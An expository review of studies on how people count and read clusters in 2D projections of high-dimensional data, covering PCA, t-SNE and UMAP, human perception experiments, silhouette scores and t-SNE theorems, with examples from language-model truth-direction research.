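# How accurately people read cluster counts and structure from 2D projections of high-dimensional data

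## High-dimensional data, flat plots and the meaning of "cluster"

Data are high-dimensional when each item has many measurements, such as the activity of thousands of genes in one cell or the brightness of every pixel in an image. If each measurement is treated as a coordinate, each item is a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are measurements. People can't see such a space directly, so researchers use dimensionality reduction, a family of methods that give each point a position on a plane, and look at the resulting scatterplot. In this report, a projection is any such plot, whatever method produced it, and a reader is a person who judges what structure it shows. Readers mostly look for clusters, which are sets of points that lie closer to each other, or more densely, than their surroundings.

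The practice has spread through biology, the humanities and machine learning, partly because it can turn up things nobody thought to test for. In their review of the field, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) quote the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". They add that a misleading visual impression is hard to overcome.

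Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied whether language models represent whether a statement is true. They assembled sets of very simple statements, including a set of 354 sentences such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". They ran the sentences through LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta, and recorded the activations, the list of numbers that a neural network computes at one layer for one input. Each sentence became a point with thousands of coordinates. In a two-dimensional plot, the true statements lay on one side and the false ones on the other, so a reader would naturally see two groups.

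Small changes in the set-up give different groups. Marks and Tegmark took their activations at the full stop ending each sentence. When they took them at the last word instead, the plot sometimes showed clumps of statements ending in "China", true and false together. In the smallest model, statements comparing two numbers grouped by whether they contained the word "eighty". A reader who reports groups in those plots is seeing real structure, but it is unrelated to whether the statements are true.

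### What each method keeps

Principal component analysis (PCA), the method behind those plots, finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. A PCA plot shows each point's position along the first two directions. The earliest one that de Bodt and colleagues could find dates from 1960 and shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles. Because PCA is linear, the plot is like a shadow of the data, cast from the angle that spreads the shadow out most. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?*, an interactive article on reading projections, uses the example of a tree, whose shadow looks like a ball of wool when the sun is overhead but shows the trunk and branches when the sun is lower. Distances can shrink in the plot but never grow, so points that appear far apart are at least that far apart in the data,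 while points that appear close together may be far apart in directions the plot leaves out. PCA keeps as much of the data's variance as any linear projection to two dimensions can, but the amount depends on the data. De Bodt and colleagues report 49.1% for 23,800 mouse brain cells, after preprocessing, and 6.6% for 485,900 paragraphs of the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a list of 768 numbers.

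t-SNE gives up on the overall spread and tries to keep near neighbours near. As van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, set it out, the program first computes how similar each point is to every other, with a high value for close points and almost nothing for distant ones. It computes similarities on the plane too, and moves the points there little by little until the two sets match as well as it can make them. Tearing neighbours apart costs a lot in this matching and putting strangers side by side costs little (the equations come later). The user has to choose a setting called perplexity, roughly the number of close neighbours each point should have, typically between 5 and 50. Around each point the program then widens or narrows the neighbourhood until it holds about that many. Since neighbourhoods stretch where points are sparse and contract where they are dense,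 differences in density tend to disappear. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, fed the method two groups, one of them ten times as dispersed as the other, and the two came out about the same size.

McInnes, Healy and Melville introduced UMAP in *UMAP* (2018), when t-SNE was the leading method for such pictures. Like t-SNE, it works from neighbours. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in the data, gives stronger links more weight, and lays out this network on the plane. The links act like springs, pulling neighbours together while all points push each other away. t-SNE fits the same description, but according to de Bodt and colleagues, the main difference is that UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, so its groups look tighter and more distinct. That tightness comes from the method and is no evidence of tighter clusters in the data. UMAP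 has its own neighbour setting, and *Basic UMAP Parameters*, in the documentation of the standard software, umap-learn, warns that low values favour very local structure, possibly at the expense of the overall structure.

These choices affect even the simplest reading, the number of clusters (usually written k). On the mouse cells, PCA showed three large classes: inhibitory neurons, excitatory neurons and non-neuronal cells. t-SNE and UMAP showed what looked like around a dozen separate families, with little sign of which class each belonged to. Both counts are defensible because the cell types are nested, so the number of clusters depends on the scale.

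A dendrogram shows nesting directly, as a tree drawn from the distances between points in the full space, without a map of their positions. Every point starts as its own group, and the two closest groups merge repeatedly until one remains. The height of each join is the distance at which the groups merged. For example, take four points on a line, at 1, 2, 6 and 8. The points at 1 and 2 join at height 1, those at 6 and 8 join at height 2, and the two pairs join at height 4, the gap between 2 and 6. These heights follow the single-linkage rule, which measures the distance between groups by their closest members; other rules give other heights and sometimes another tree. A dendrogram keeps the order and distance of the merges but loses most of the individual distances, since n points have only n − 1 merges. It also doesn't settle where to cut the tree to get k groups, which is a separate research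 problem. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?* gives an example with ten artificial blobs in which the tree shows all ten, while readers may not be able to tell them apart in a PCA plot.

### A score for clusters

Whether clusters in a tree or plot look "well separated" is a matter of judgment. The usual measure of separation is the silhouette score, from *Silhouettes* (Rousseeuw, 1987). For one point, let a be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is b − a divided by the larger of the two, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The score for a whole grouping is the average over its points.

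With the four points above and the clusters {1, 2} and {6, 8}, the point at 2 has a = 1. Its distances to the other cluster are 4 and 6, so b = 5 and the score is (5 − 1)/5 = 0.8. The other three points score 0.83, 0.56 and 0.69, so the average is 0.72, which indicates clear separation. Grouping the same points as {1, 6} and {2, 8} lowers the average to −0.36. The score measures the quality of a particular grouping, so a low score may mean that the points were grouped badly, even if the data contain clear clusters.

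The score also rewards compact clusters, so two obvious groups can score badly. If the groups are two long parallel lines of points, for example, a point at one end is closer to much of the other line than to the far end of its own. The score can also differ greatly depending on whether it is computed on the original coordinates or on the plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, prove that a t-SNE plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data whose own score is as close to 0 as one likes.

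### Where a reading can go wrong

Getting from a set of activations to a claim such as "this model represents truth" takes three steps, and any one of them can fail even when the other two succeed.

A flat plot generally can't preserve all the distances in high-dimensional data. The 354 Spanish–English statements have 62,481 distances between them, but a flat plot can fix only 705 of these, by the formula in *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?*, which allows 2n − 3 for n points. The rest may be distorted. The plot can then show a group that is not a cluster in the high-dimensional data (a false cluster) or hide a cluster that the data do contain (a missed cluster). Wattenberg and colleagues produced false clusters from pure noise. They drew 500 points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions, and t-SNE at a perplexity of 2 broke them into dramatic clumps. Even a careful reader can't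 tell that such clumps are false without already knowing what noise looks like at that setting.

Readers can count different numbers of clusters in the same plot. If two blobs touch at the edge, one reader may count two clusters and another may count one with a narrow middle. De Bodt and colleagues attribute the readability of scatterplots to the Gestalt principles of perception, by which people take things near each other to be similar and things in separate areas to be distinct. People do this whether or not distance in the plot is meaningful.

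People can claim much more than a plot shows. Marks and Tegmark supported their claim with evidence beyond their plots. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a label from activations, on one set of statements and tested them on others. They also shifted activations inside the model to see whether its answers changed. Even so, they concede that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" with statements this uncontroversial.

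Readers can also go wrong by concluding from a plot with no visible groups that the data contain no information about the categories. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, used PCA to reduce activations with 4,000 to 5,000 coordinates to two. Statements about cities separated cleanly into true and false, but more varied claims on many subjects merged into one cloud at every layer. In the plot's caption, they interpret this overlap as a sign of limited linear separability. Yet their linear probes, trained on the simpler statements, kept some ability to tell true from false on these varied claims. The overlap shows only that truth is not what varies most in the data. Long and colleagues give the same explanation in their text, where they say that wording and sentence structure dominate the first two PCA directions.

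When someone misreads a plot, the error alone rarely shows which step went wrong. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?* cites a survey by Sedlmair and colleagues of 22 people who had used dimensionality reduction to analyse data, of whom 13 struggled and 6 failed. We can't tell from these counts whether they needed a better method or more practice at reading plots.

### Accurate by what standard?

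A reading is accurate only relative to some right answer, and experimenters have used three kinds.

The easiest standard to apply is agreement with other readers. Researchers show many people the same plot and compare their counts or outlines. This isolates how people read the plot, because everyone sees the same picture and the original data aren't used. But without the original data, the standard can't be used to detect false clusters. If thirty people all circle the same clump in a plot of pure noise, their answers count as accurate because they agree.

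Checking a plot against class labels uses information from outside the plot. A class label is a category that someone has attached to a point, such as "true statement" or "handwritten 7". Many datasets come with labels, so the comparison takes little extra work, and developers of new projection methods rely on it. *MAPLE* (2026), which proposes one such method, evaluates its plots with 17 label-based measures. One of them, neighbourhood hit, is the share of a point's nearest neighbours that have the same label; on images of handwritten digits it is 0.922 for the new method and 0.911 for UMAP. The paper acknowledges Jeon and colleagues' objection that classes do not always correspond to clusters, and replies that its datasets have well-defined classes. That reply seems inadequate, because well-defined classes are not always well separated. The digits are a fair test because their classes are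 also well separated. "True" and "false" are about as well defined as classes can be, but on varied claims they overlapped completely in the PCA plot.

Labels cause a second problem when they appear in the plot. According to *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021), most earlier experiments with readers used scatterplots coloured by class. Colour shows readers where the groups are supposed to be, so they only have to judge how well the given groups separate, which is easier than finding them. The same paper criticises a study with single-colour plots because it scored only the number of clusters readers identified. A reader could find the right number of clusters in the wrong places and still get a perfect score.

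Planted clusters come closest to a known answer. The experimenter generates the data, say from five round clouds in 50 dimensions, and so knows k and every point's membership. This lets the experimenter identify a wrong reading even when all readers share it. One drawback is that activations may look nothing like round clouds. The other is that planting two clusters does not guarantee that the data has two. The combined density of two bell-shaped clouds of equal size and width has two peaks only when their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Otherwise it has one peak, and a reader who correctly answers "one" is marked wrong.

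### Classes that are not clusters

The same thing happens more often with labels. Suppose a researcher measures a thousand adults and labels everyone above 170 cm "tall" and the rest "short". Height predicts the label without error, but there is no gap at 170 cm, because many people are within a centimetre of it on either side. Someone who sees the unlabelled measurements and reports one group has described the geometry correctly, even though the answer doesn't match the two labels.

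In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) plotted the activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on 250 pairs of factual statements. The statements in each pair differed by one word, which made one true and the other false. The centres of the true and false clouds were close together relative to the clouds' spread (a ratio of 0.55, where anything under 1 means overlap), and no distinct clumps appeared in three dimensions either. Yet along a single direction, a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one about 80% of the time. A reader who answered "one cloud" would describe the geometry correctly but would be marked wrong in a study that used truth labels as its standard.

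A class can also contain several clusters. *A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (2019) describes a dataset in which the class "abnormal" split into two dense regions under t-SNE, and concludes that the class is certainly not a single cluster in the original space. The t-SNE plot alone doesn't support that conclusion, because t-SNE can make noise look clustered. The paper's PCA plot is better evidence, because a linear projection cannot create a gap that the data lack. In that plot, the class formed one large dense region and two smaller separate ones.

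Several classes can also share one cluster. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) discusses a dataset with six class labels. In the projection, class 5 is fairly well separated, classes 3 and 4 mix, and so do classes 0, 1 and 2. A reader who counts three groups may well have found every cluster, even though there are six classes.

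## Counting groups in plain scatterplots

To find out how much of a misreading comes from the reader rather than the projection, experimenters show people dots plotted directly in 2D, with no high-dimensional data behind them, and ask how many groups they see. Any disagreement must then come from the people or from the drawing.

Lewis (2009), in *Finding a Better k*, showed 18 undergraduates 50 displays of white dots on a black background. Each student saw every display four times, at two sizes and in two rotations, for a total of 200 trials with no time limit. Lewis told the students to look for the bigger picture, to ignore any answer above 20, and to give more than one number if more than one seemed right. Nineteen displays showed Gaussian clouds, and three of these displays also had random dots scattered on top. Eight contained lines and circles, 11 contained other artificial patterns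 that Lewis had distorted, three were 2D plots of real data, and nine were pure random noise.

### Two ways of counting

In interviews afterwards, 13 of the 18 students said they had looked for the densest areas, perhaps with empty space between them, and 11 said they had counted shapes or blobs. Nine had done both. The two methods often give the same number, but they can differ, as when two long lines of dots cross in an X. A reader who goes by density counts one group because no empty space divides the dots, while a reader who goes by shape counts two lines. On several displays where the methods conflict, the distribution of the students' answers had two separate peaks.

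The peaks could come from two groups of students who saw the displays differently, or from students who each saw both groupings. The data can't separate these explanations because Lewis pooled the answers over students, sizes and rotations, and any student could give two numbers for one display. An average would be misleading in either case. If half the answers are 2 and half are 6, the mean is 4, even though nobody gave that answer.

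A few students used their own rules. One grouped shapes by orientation. Another grouped them by kind, so a display of circles and lines had two groups no matter how many of each it contained. A third looked for small clusters first and then combined them into larger ones, which is roughly how a dendrogram is built.

The nine noise displays held between 8 and 10,000 dots at uniformly random positions. Lewis included them partly to see how far people find patterns that the underlying distribution doesn't justify, which is the closest this experiment comes to testing for false clusters. But Lewis gives no separate figures for them, and reports only that even simple displays with fewer than 20 dots can have many possible interpretations. It is also unclear what would count as a mistake. Eight random dots nearly always leave a gap somewhere, so a student who sees two groups of four has seen a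 real gap on the screen, but would be wrong to expect the same gap in another random draw.

Lewis then compared the students with two programs for choosing k, one for each of the main methods. The Eigengap algorithm, which uses density, models a walker who hops randomly from dot to dot, favors short hops, and so rarely leaves a group surrounded by a wide gap. Each such group produces one large eigenvalue in the matrix of hopping probabilities, and the algorithm takes k from the biggest drop between consecutive eigenvalues. With more hops, the walker crosses more gaps and groups merge, so the algorithm also returns smaller values of k. PG-means, which uses shape, fits one Gaussian cloud to the dots, projects both onto ten random lines, and tests whether they match on every line. If any test fails, it adds another cloud and tries again until all the tests pass, then returns a single value of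 k.

The comparison used Kullback–Leibler divergence. For one display, let p(k) be the share of students who answered k, and q(k) the probability that the program assigns to k. The divergence is the sum over k of p(k) log(p(k)/q(k)). It is 0 when the two distributions match and grows when the program assigns low probability to answers that students often gave. The total over the 50 displays was 269.1 for Eigengap, 316.2 for PG-means and 245.8 for a simple combination of the two.

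The combination did best, which fits the interviews, in which half the students described both methods. The size of the gaps is harder to interpret. The formula gives infinity whenever people chose a number to which the program assigns zero probability, which would happen constantly with a program that returns one answer. Lewis's totals are finite, so the calculation must have given those numbers some small probability. The totals depend on that probability, which the paper doesn't report.

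### One group or more than one

People disagree even about whether a scatterplot shows one cluster or more than one. In *ClustMe* (Abbas, Aupetit and colleagues, 2019), 34 people made this judgment for 1,000 single-colour scatterplots, each generated from two Gaussian clouds with carefully varied settings. Because two such clouds can merge into one, the researchers used people's judgments as the standard rather than the number of clouds generated.

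*Toward Perception-Based Evaluation of Clustering Techniques for Visual Analytics* (Aupetit, Sedlmair and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on the same data, shows five of the plots with the share of people who saw more than one cluster: 2.9%, 17.6%, 58.8%, 64.7% and 100%. On the 58.8% plot, 20 people saw more than one cluster and 14 saw only one, so two readers picked at random would agree half the time, the same rate as if both had guessed at random. On the 17.6% plot, they would agree 70% of the time. The five plots illustrate the range, but we can't tell from them how common such splits were among the 1,000.

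Researchers who don't trust their visual judgment may prefer to use a clustering algorithm. Aupetit and colleagues ran 1,437 variants of common algorithms on the 1,000 plots and used a kappa index to measure how well each variant agreed with the 34 people. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and anything above 0.6 is conventionally considered substantial.

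The best variants, which reached 0.81, fitted several Gaussian clouds and then merged those that overlapped too much. The median for this family was only 0.27, even though the plots came from Gaussian clouds. Tree-building methods, which produce dendrograms, reached 0.78 when they measured the distance between two groups as the average distance between their members. Single linkage, which uses only the closest pair, did poorly. Many tree variants scored near 0 because they gave the same answer for every plot. DBSCAN and CLIQUE, which look for dense regions, did not get beyond slight agreement with people under any of 780 settings.

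An algorithm with the right settings can therefore stand in for a typical reader on plots like these. But Aupetit and colleagues needed 34,000 human judgments to find those settings, and they may not suit other plots.

### How the drawing changes the count

Anyone making a scatterplot has to choose the number, size and transparency of the dots and the size of the picture. Quadri and Rosen (2020) tested several of these choices in *Modeling the Influence of Visual Density on Cluster Perception in Scatterplots*. In their main experiment, 40 people recruited online each counted clusters in 60 plots, with 20 seconds per plot. Each plot measured 550 by 550 pixels and contained between 4 and 12 Gaussian clouds at random positions, plus one noise dot for every ten others. Quadri and Rosen varied the number of dots (500, 2,500 or 12,500), the area of each dot (1 to 7 pixels) and the spread of the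 clouds (a standard deviation of 25 to 85 pixels).

On average, people counted 3.74 fewer clusters than the researchers had generated. Much of this shortfall probably comes from overlap. In the plots with the widest clusters, all the centres had to fall inside a square 380 pixels wide. Equal clusters form separate peaks only if their centres are at least two standard deviations apart, which was 170 pixels in these plots. At most nine centres fit in the square at that spacing, so a reader who reported all 12 clusters in such a plot would be guessing.

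The spread of the clouds had by far the largest effect on the error, with a partial eta-squared of 0.32. Partial eta-squared is roughly the share of the variation that a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside. The number of dots had a small effect (0.029). Quadri and Rosen detected no effect of dot area (0.0002), even though each person saw the same 15 sets of dots at all four sizes.

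Quadri and Rosen then tried to predict people's counts from the picture alone. Their model uses a merge tree, which records how separate regions join as a threshold rises. For black dots on white, it works like this:

1. Divide the plot into squares of 20 by 20 pixels and count the white pixels in each. Dense areas have low counts.
2. Raise a threshold from zero. At each level, keep the squares whose count is at or below the threshold, and treat neighbouring squares as one region.
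3. Note the level at which each region first appears. When two regions meet, the one that appeared later ends, and the other continues.
4. Subtract the level at which a region appeared from the level at which it ended. The difference is the region's persistence.
5. Count the regions whose persistence is above a cut-off. This is the predicted number of clusters.

For example, a row of five squares might have 100, 300, 150, 200 and 180 white pixels. Regions appear at 100, 150 and 180. At 200, the region that appeared at 180 meets its neighbour and ends, with a persistence of 20. At 300, the region that appeared at 150 ends, with a persistence of 150. The region that appeared at 100 never ends. A cut-off of 10 gives three clusters, a cut-off of 50 gives two, and a cut-off of 200 gives one. The cut-off therefore sets how far density must dip between two dense areas for them to count as separate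 clusters.

Quadri and Rosen fitted the cut-off to people's answers as a linear formula in the number of dots and their area. This formula changed the average error from −3.74 to 0.18 and reduced the standard deviation of the errors from 3.00 to 1.58. They measured these errors on the same 2,364 answers they had used to fit the formula, but a formula with three coefficients is unlikely to overfit that many answers by much. An alternative model used only the distances between the planted centres and merged them, in effect, by single linkage. It did worse, with an average error of 1.12 and a standard deviation of 2.64, even though it had information about the centres that readers lack. When asked how they had counted, 65% of people mentioned density and 25% mentioned the distance between clusters, which also suggests that density mattered more.

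The direct comparison showed no change in people's counts with dot size, but it covered only small dots, which would fill at most 29% of the picture if spread out evenly. Quadri and Rosen still conclude that dot size matters, because it affects the errors of the density model. That inference is weak, since the fault may lie with the model, which did worst on the smallest dots.

The evidence on opacity is similarly indirect. In a follow-up with another 40 people, Quadri and Rosen put 200,000 dots in each plot and drew them at 1%, 10% or 100% opacity. They found that opacity had a moderate effect on the model's errors, but they don't report how people's raw counts changed. Opacity can almost certainly matter in such crowded plots, since solid dots eventually cover every gap. On a PCA plot of handwritten digits, the model predicts no separate clusters at 50% or 100% opacity and up to three at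 5% or 10%, but no reader counted the clusters in that plot.

Quadri, Nieves and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Scatterplot Design Optimization for Clustering Identification*, turned the model into a tool that chooses which dots to draw, how large and how opaque. It gives a drawing a higher score when a wider range of cut-offs produces the same number of clusters. In the example above, every cut-off between 20 and 150 gives two clusters, so "two" is a fairly robust reading. In an online test with 70 people, the score predicted well how clearly the clusters showed, especially when it was high. But the tool uses only the plotted dots, not the high-dimensional data, so with a projection it would make false clusters stand out as readily as real ones.

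The size of the whole plot may matter too. In *Offsetting Perceptual Bias in Visual Clustering*, Yang, Jeon and Seo (2024) had 20 people outline clusters in plots 50 or 350 pixels wide, to imitate a phone and a large monitor. People outlined more clusters in the large plots. (The paper's introduction states the opposite, but its results and discussion both support this finding.) The dots were 8 pixels in both sizes, so they were seven times as large relative to the plot's width in the small plots. Crowding may therefore explain the result as well as plot size does.

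In Yang and colleagues' second experiment, 20 new participants counted the clusters in a plot and later counted them again at a different picture size. With 20 plots each, there should have been 400 such pairs, and the count stayed the same in only 34. For the rest, the researchers changed the dot size one pixel at a time, up to five times, to see whether people would return to their first count. People did so in 70.7% of these cases, which the researchers take as proof that dot size can offset picture size. But the experiment did not control for inconsistency. Nobody recounted an unchanged plot, and a person who counts a difficult plot five more times may well reach the first number again by luck. Still, the low agreement between the first two counts suggests that the same reader may count different numbers of clusters in the same data.

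Density also changes how far apart groups look. In *Role of Human Perception in Cluster-based Visual Analysis of Multidimensional Data Projections*, Etemadpour, Motta and colleagues (2014) asked 31 students which of two artificial clusters was closer to a reference dot or cluster drawn between them. The reference was equally far from the nearest dot of each. When the two clusters were alike, the answers split about evenly. When one was less dense, 93.6% of the students said it was closer to a single reference dot, and 87.1% said it was closer to a reference cluster. The sparse cluster had the same number of dots over a larger area, so its centre was farther away. Giving one cluster more dots at the same density made no significant difference. An elongated cluster looked closer than a round one to 74.2% of the students, but only when the reference was a single dot and the cluster didn't point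 towards it.

These students judged distances and didn't count clusters. If a sparse group looks closer to its neighbours than it is, readers might merge it with them too readily, but nobody has tested that here. A separate group of 30 students counted clusters in projections of real data, some of which Etemadpour and colleagues had rotated by 45 or 60 degrees. Rotation made a significant difference in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance at the usual 5% level.

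### Small numbers at a glance

Counting may add errors of its own, even when the groups are easy to see. People can usually recognise up to four or five items instantly, without counting them, which psychologists call subitizing. Wang, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Visualization Perception with Psychological Phenomena*, looked for the same limit in scatterplots with 2 to 15 classes, each with its own colour or dot shape.

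In the task closest to counting clusters, 205 people estimated the number of classes in a plot after seeing it for 3 or 10 seconds. With five classes and three seconds, nearly 80% of the answers were correct. Going from five to six classes lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points at three seconds and 16 at ten seconds, whereas each extra class below six lowered it by only 3 or 4 points. Drawing fewer dots per class slightly reduced accuracy in this task.

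The other two tasks have less to do with cluster counts, since nobody had to say how many groups there were. In one, people picked the class with the strongest correlation. In the other, which Wang and colleagues call clustering judgment, they picked the most tightly packed class. Accuracy on both tasks also fell between five and six classes, by 12 and 14 points.

Even the counting task differs from reading a plain plot, because people could use the colours and shapes to see which dots belonged together, and classes could overlap. Colours and shapes also become harder to tell apart as their number grows, which isn't a problem with separate blobs. So a drop in accuracy at about six well-separated blobs is plausible but unproven. If it exists, it would explain some of the shortfall in Quadri and Rosen's experiment, where most plots had at least six planted clouds.

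### How much readers disagree

The largest set of outlines comes from *HPSCAN* (Hartwig, v. Onzenoodt and colleagues, 2023). Hartwig and colleagues took tables from the US government's open data site, sampled 512 rows from each and used PCA and t-SNE to make 1,464 plots. They recruited 384 people online, who coloured the clusters they saw with up to 20 colours and left stray dots black. Participants could also tick a box to say they saw no cluster. At least five people worked on each plot. Although the plots are projections, the study compared readers only with each other, so the plots count as plain scatterplots here.

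Their agreement score is the share of pairs of dots on which two readers agree, meaning that both put the two dots in the same cluster or both put them in different clusters. The average was 81.9%, which is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who sorted the dots into five equal clusters at random would agree on about 68% of pairs. Readers who count different numbers of clusters can also score high. If one sees five equal clusters and another merges two of them, they still agree on 92% of pairs.

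Agreement also varied widely around the average. Five readers reached 99.79% agreement on one plot but less than 50% on another, where one of the five saw no clusters. Of the 1,171 plots that Hartwig and colleagues used to train a neural network to imitate readers, 448 (38%) reached 90% agreement and 288 (25%) were below 70%. Untrained people could disagree more, because everyone in the study had watched a video with examples of good and bad clustering and had to pass a practice round with obvious clusters.

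*CLAMS* (Jeon, Quadri and colleagues, 2023) calls this variation between readers cluster ambiguity and introduces a measure that predicts it from the plot alone. A regression model estimates how separable people will find each pair of clusters, using features found to affect this judgment, such as how close the clusters are and how much they differ in size. The measure then combines the estimates over all pairs. According to Hartwig and colleagues, the CLAMS data set contains 1,080 responses from 18 people, who each marked the clusters in 60 synthetic plots. The measure predicted ambiguity better than widely used clustering algorithms did, and about as well as human annotators. An analyst could use it to check a plot for ambiguity before relying on anyone's count.

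The likely error in a single count depends mostly on the gaps between groups. Readers hardly differ when there are no more than about five groups, all surrounded by wide empty space, but they can split evenly between one and two when two groups touch. For crowded plots, Quadri and Rosen's experiment gives a rough upper limit on how much readers differ. Each person saw newly generated plots, so two readers can't be compared directly, but the residual standard deviation of 1.58 includes both the differences between readers and the model's errors. One person's count of a plot with 4 to 12 overlapping groups is therefore typically uncertain by one or two, even before a projection distorts the data.

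## What projection does to structure before anyone looks

Some of the error in reading a projection is already in the plot before anyone looks at it. Researchers can study this part without recruiting participants, using proofs to show which errors a method can make and computations on real data to show how large those errors get.

### How t-SNE places points

Most of the proofs concern t-SNE and start from its equations. Let d(i,j) be the distance between points i and j in the data. For each point i, the program gives every other point j a probability of being i's neighbour:

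p(j|i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum covers every point k except i, so the probabilities for i add up to 1. The width σᵢ controls how fast the probability falls with distance. The program adjusts σᵢ for each point until the entropy of the probabilities, −Σ p log₂ p, equals the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. If 30 points shared the probability equally, the perplexity would be 30.

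The program then combines the two directions, so that each pair among the n points has a single value:

p(i,j) = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

Similarity in the plot has a different formula. If e(i,j) is the distance between the two points on the plane, then

q(i,j) = (1 + e(i,j)²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + e(k,l)²)⁻¹

where the sum covers all pairs. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities, the same measure that Lewis used to compare programs with students:

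loss = Σ p(i,j) log(p(i,j) / q(i,j))

The program starts from random positions and stops when no small step lowers the loss. Because each term is multiplied by p(i,j), separating neighbours raises the loss much more than placing points side by side that are far apart in the original data.

Weight also falls with distance at different rates in the two formulas, which stretches gaps. In the data, a point 2σ away has about 1/7 of the weight of a point at distance zero, and a point 4σ away has about 1/3,000. To match those ratios, the two points would have to be about 2.5 and 55 units away in the plot.

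### When clusters in the data appear in the plot

For about the first 250 steps, a phase called early exaggeration, the standard t-SNE software multiplies every p(i,j) by a factor, usually 12, so that attraction dominates. In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved that each cluster shrinks exponentially fast into a small ball during this phase. They count m points as a cluster only if every pair has a p(i,j) of at least 1/(10nm). The ball is smaller when less of the probability goes to points in other clusters. With the usual settings, the proof covers data sets of up to about 20,000 points.

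Two balls could still overlap. Linderman and Steinerberger considered this extremely unlikely from a random start, and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, proved that with high probability it does not happen if the data meet three conditions. Let b be a typical squared distance within a cluster.

- **Round clusters:** No two members have a squared distance below b/(1 + γ), and every member has just over half of its cluster within b.
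- **Separation:** Squared distances between two clusters are at least 1 + γ log n times the larger of their two values of b.
- **Size:** No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points.

With 10,000 points and γ = 0.1, for example, squared distances within a cluster can be at most 9% below the typical value, and those between clusters must be at least 1.9 times that value. t-SNE then places the members of each cluster at most half as far from each other as from any point outside it.

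Round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions meet these conditions when their centres are about d^(1/4) standard deviations apart, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each cloud has a radius of about d^(1/2) standard deviations, so in 10,000 dimensions the centres need to be only about 10 standard deviations apart, even though each cloud's radius is about 100. In an example from Arora and colleagues, t-SNE separated ten Gaussian clouds, with centres half a radius apart, that PCA merged into a single mass.

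Real clusters often aren't round. Bergam and colleagues cite experiments by Zhirong Yang and colleagues in which t-SNE, even after reasonable tuning, failed to show clear clusters in real data sets. Those data sets did not meet the conditions of the theorem. t-SNE can also distort shapes that aren't clusters. When Linderman and Steinerberger ran it at its default settings on points along a simple line, the plot came out tangled.

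A reader has to infer the data's structure from the plot, which is the reverse of what these guarantees cover. Linderman and Steinerberger also argue that if clustered data produce k separate groups in the plot, at suitable settings, the data contain exactly k clusters. But this assumes that the data are clustered, which is often what the reader is trying to find out. The argument therefore doesn't cover data like Wattenberg and colleagues' round cloud of noise, which t-SNE broke into clumps.

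### A constant that cancels

The theorem by Bergam and colleagues that a perfectly clustered t-SNE plot can come from barely clustered data rests on what happens when someone adds the same constant C to every squared distance. Each exponential in the first equation then splits in two:

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) × exp(−C / 2σ²)

For a given point i, the last factor is the same for every other point. It appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. At any given σ, the probabilities and their entropy are therefore unchanged, and the program chooses the same σ as before. Every later step uses only the probabilities, so each possible plot has the same loss as before.

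We can always build data with these larger distances by giving each point its own new dimension and moving it √(C/2) along that dimension. Any two points then differ in two new dimensions, each of which adds C/2 to their squared distance.

For example, two equal groups might have squared distances of 1 between all points in the same group and 4 between all points in different groups. The distances are then 1 and 2, so every point has a silhouette score of (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding C = 100 to every squared distance gives 101 and 104, so the distances become about 10.05 and 10.20. The silhouette score falls to (10.20 − 10.05)/10.20, or about 0.015. But at σ = 1, a member of a point's own group is still about 4.5 times as likely to be its neighbour as a member of the other group, and the t-SNE plot is unchanged.

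Bergam and colleagues show that this works for any data set with a positive silhouette score, and can reduce that score to any fraction of its original value. They applied it to measurements of 2,638 blood cells in 50 dimensions. The real data and an "impostor" with much weaker clusters gave t-SNE plots that were hard to tell apart. UMAP moved the groups around, but its two plots also looked much alike.

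Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so every point keeps the same nearest neighbours. If clusters are defined by neighbours, the weakened data still contain the same clusters. The proof shows only that the plot doesn't reveal how strong they are. A dendrogram would. In the example above, points within a group join at a height of 1 and the groups join at 2. After the change, the heights are 10.05 and 10.20.

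The same property can also be useful, because independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE in effect subtracts it. Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances between points became nearly equal, but the t-SNE plots hardly changed.

### Near-identical data, different plots

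A second theorem follows from the cancelling constant. Any two t-SNE plots with the same number of points, however different they look, can come from nearly identical data sets. Adding an enormous constant to all the squared distances in the two original data sets doesn't change either plot. Shrinking both data sets until the typical distance is 1 doesn't change the plots either, because σ shrinks in proportion. All the distances in both data sets are then almost exactly 1, so the data sets are nearly identical.

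Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart. Carefully chosen changes of at most 1% in the squared distances produced very different plots, both in t-SNE and in UMAP. Real data don't change in such a deliberate way, but distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, and then small differences, whether signal or noise, can determine the whole plot.

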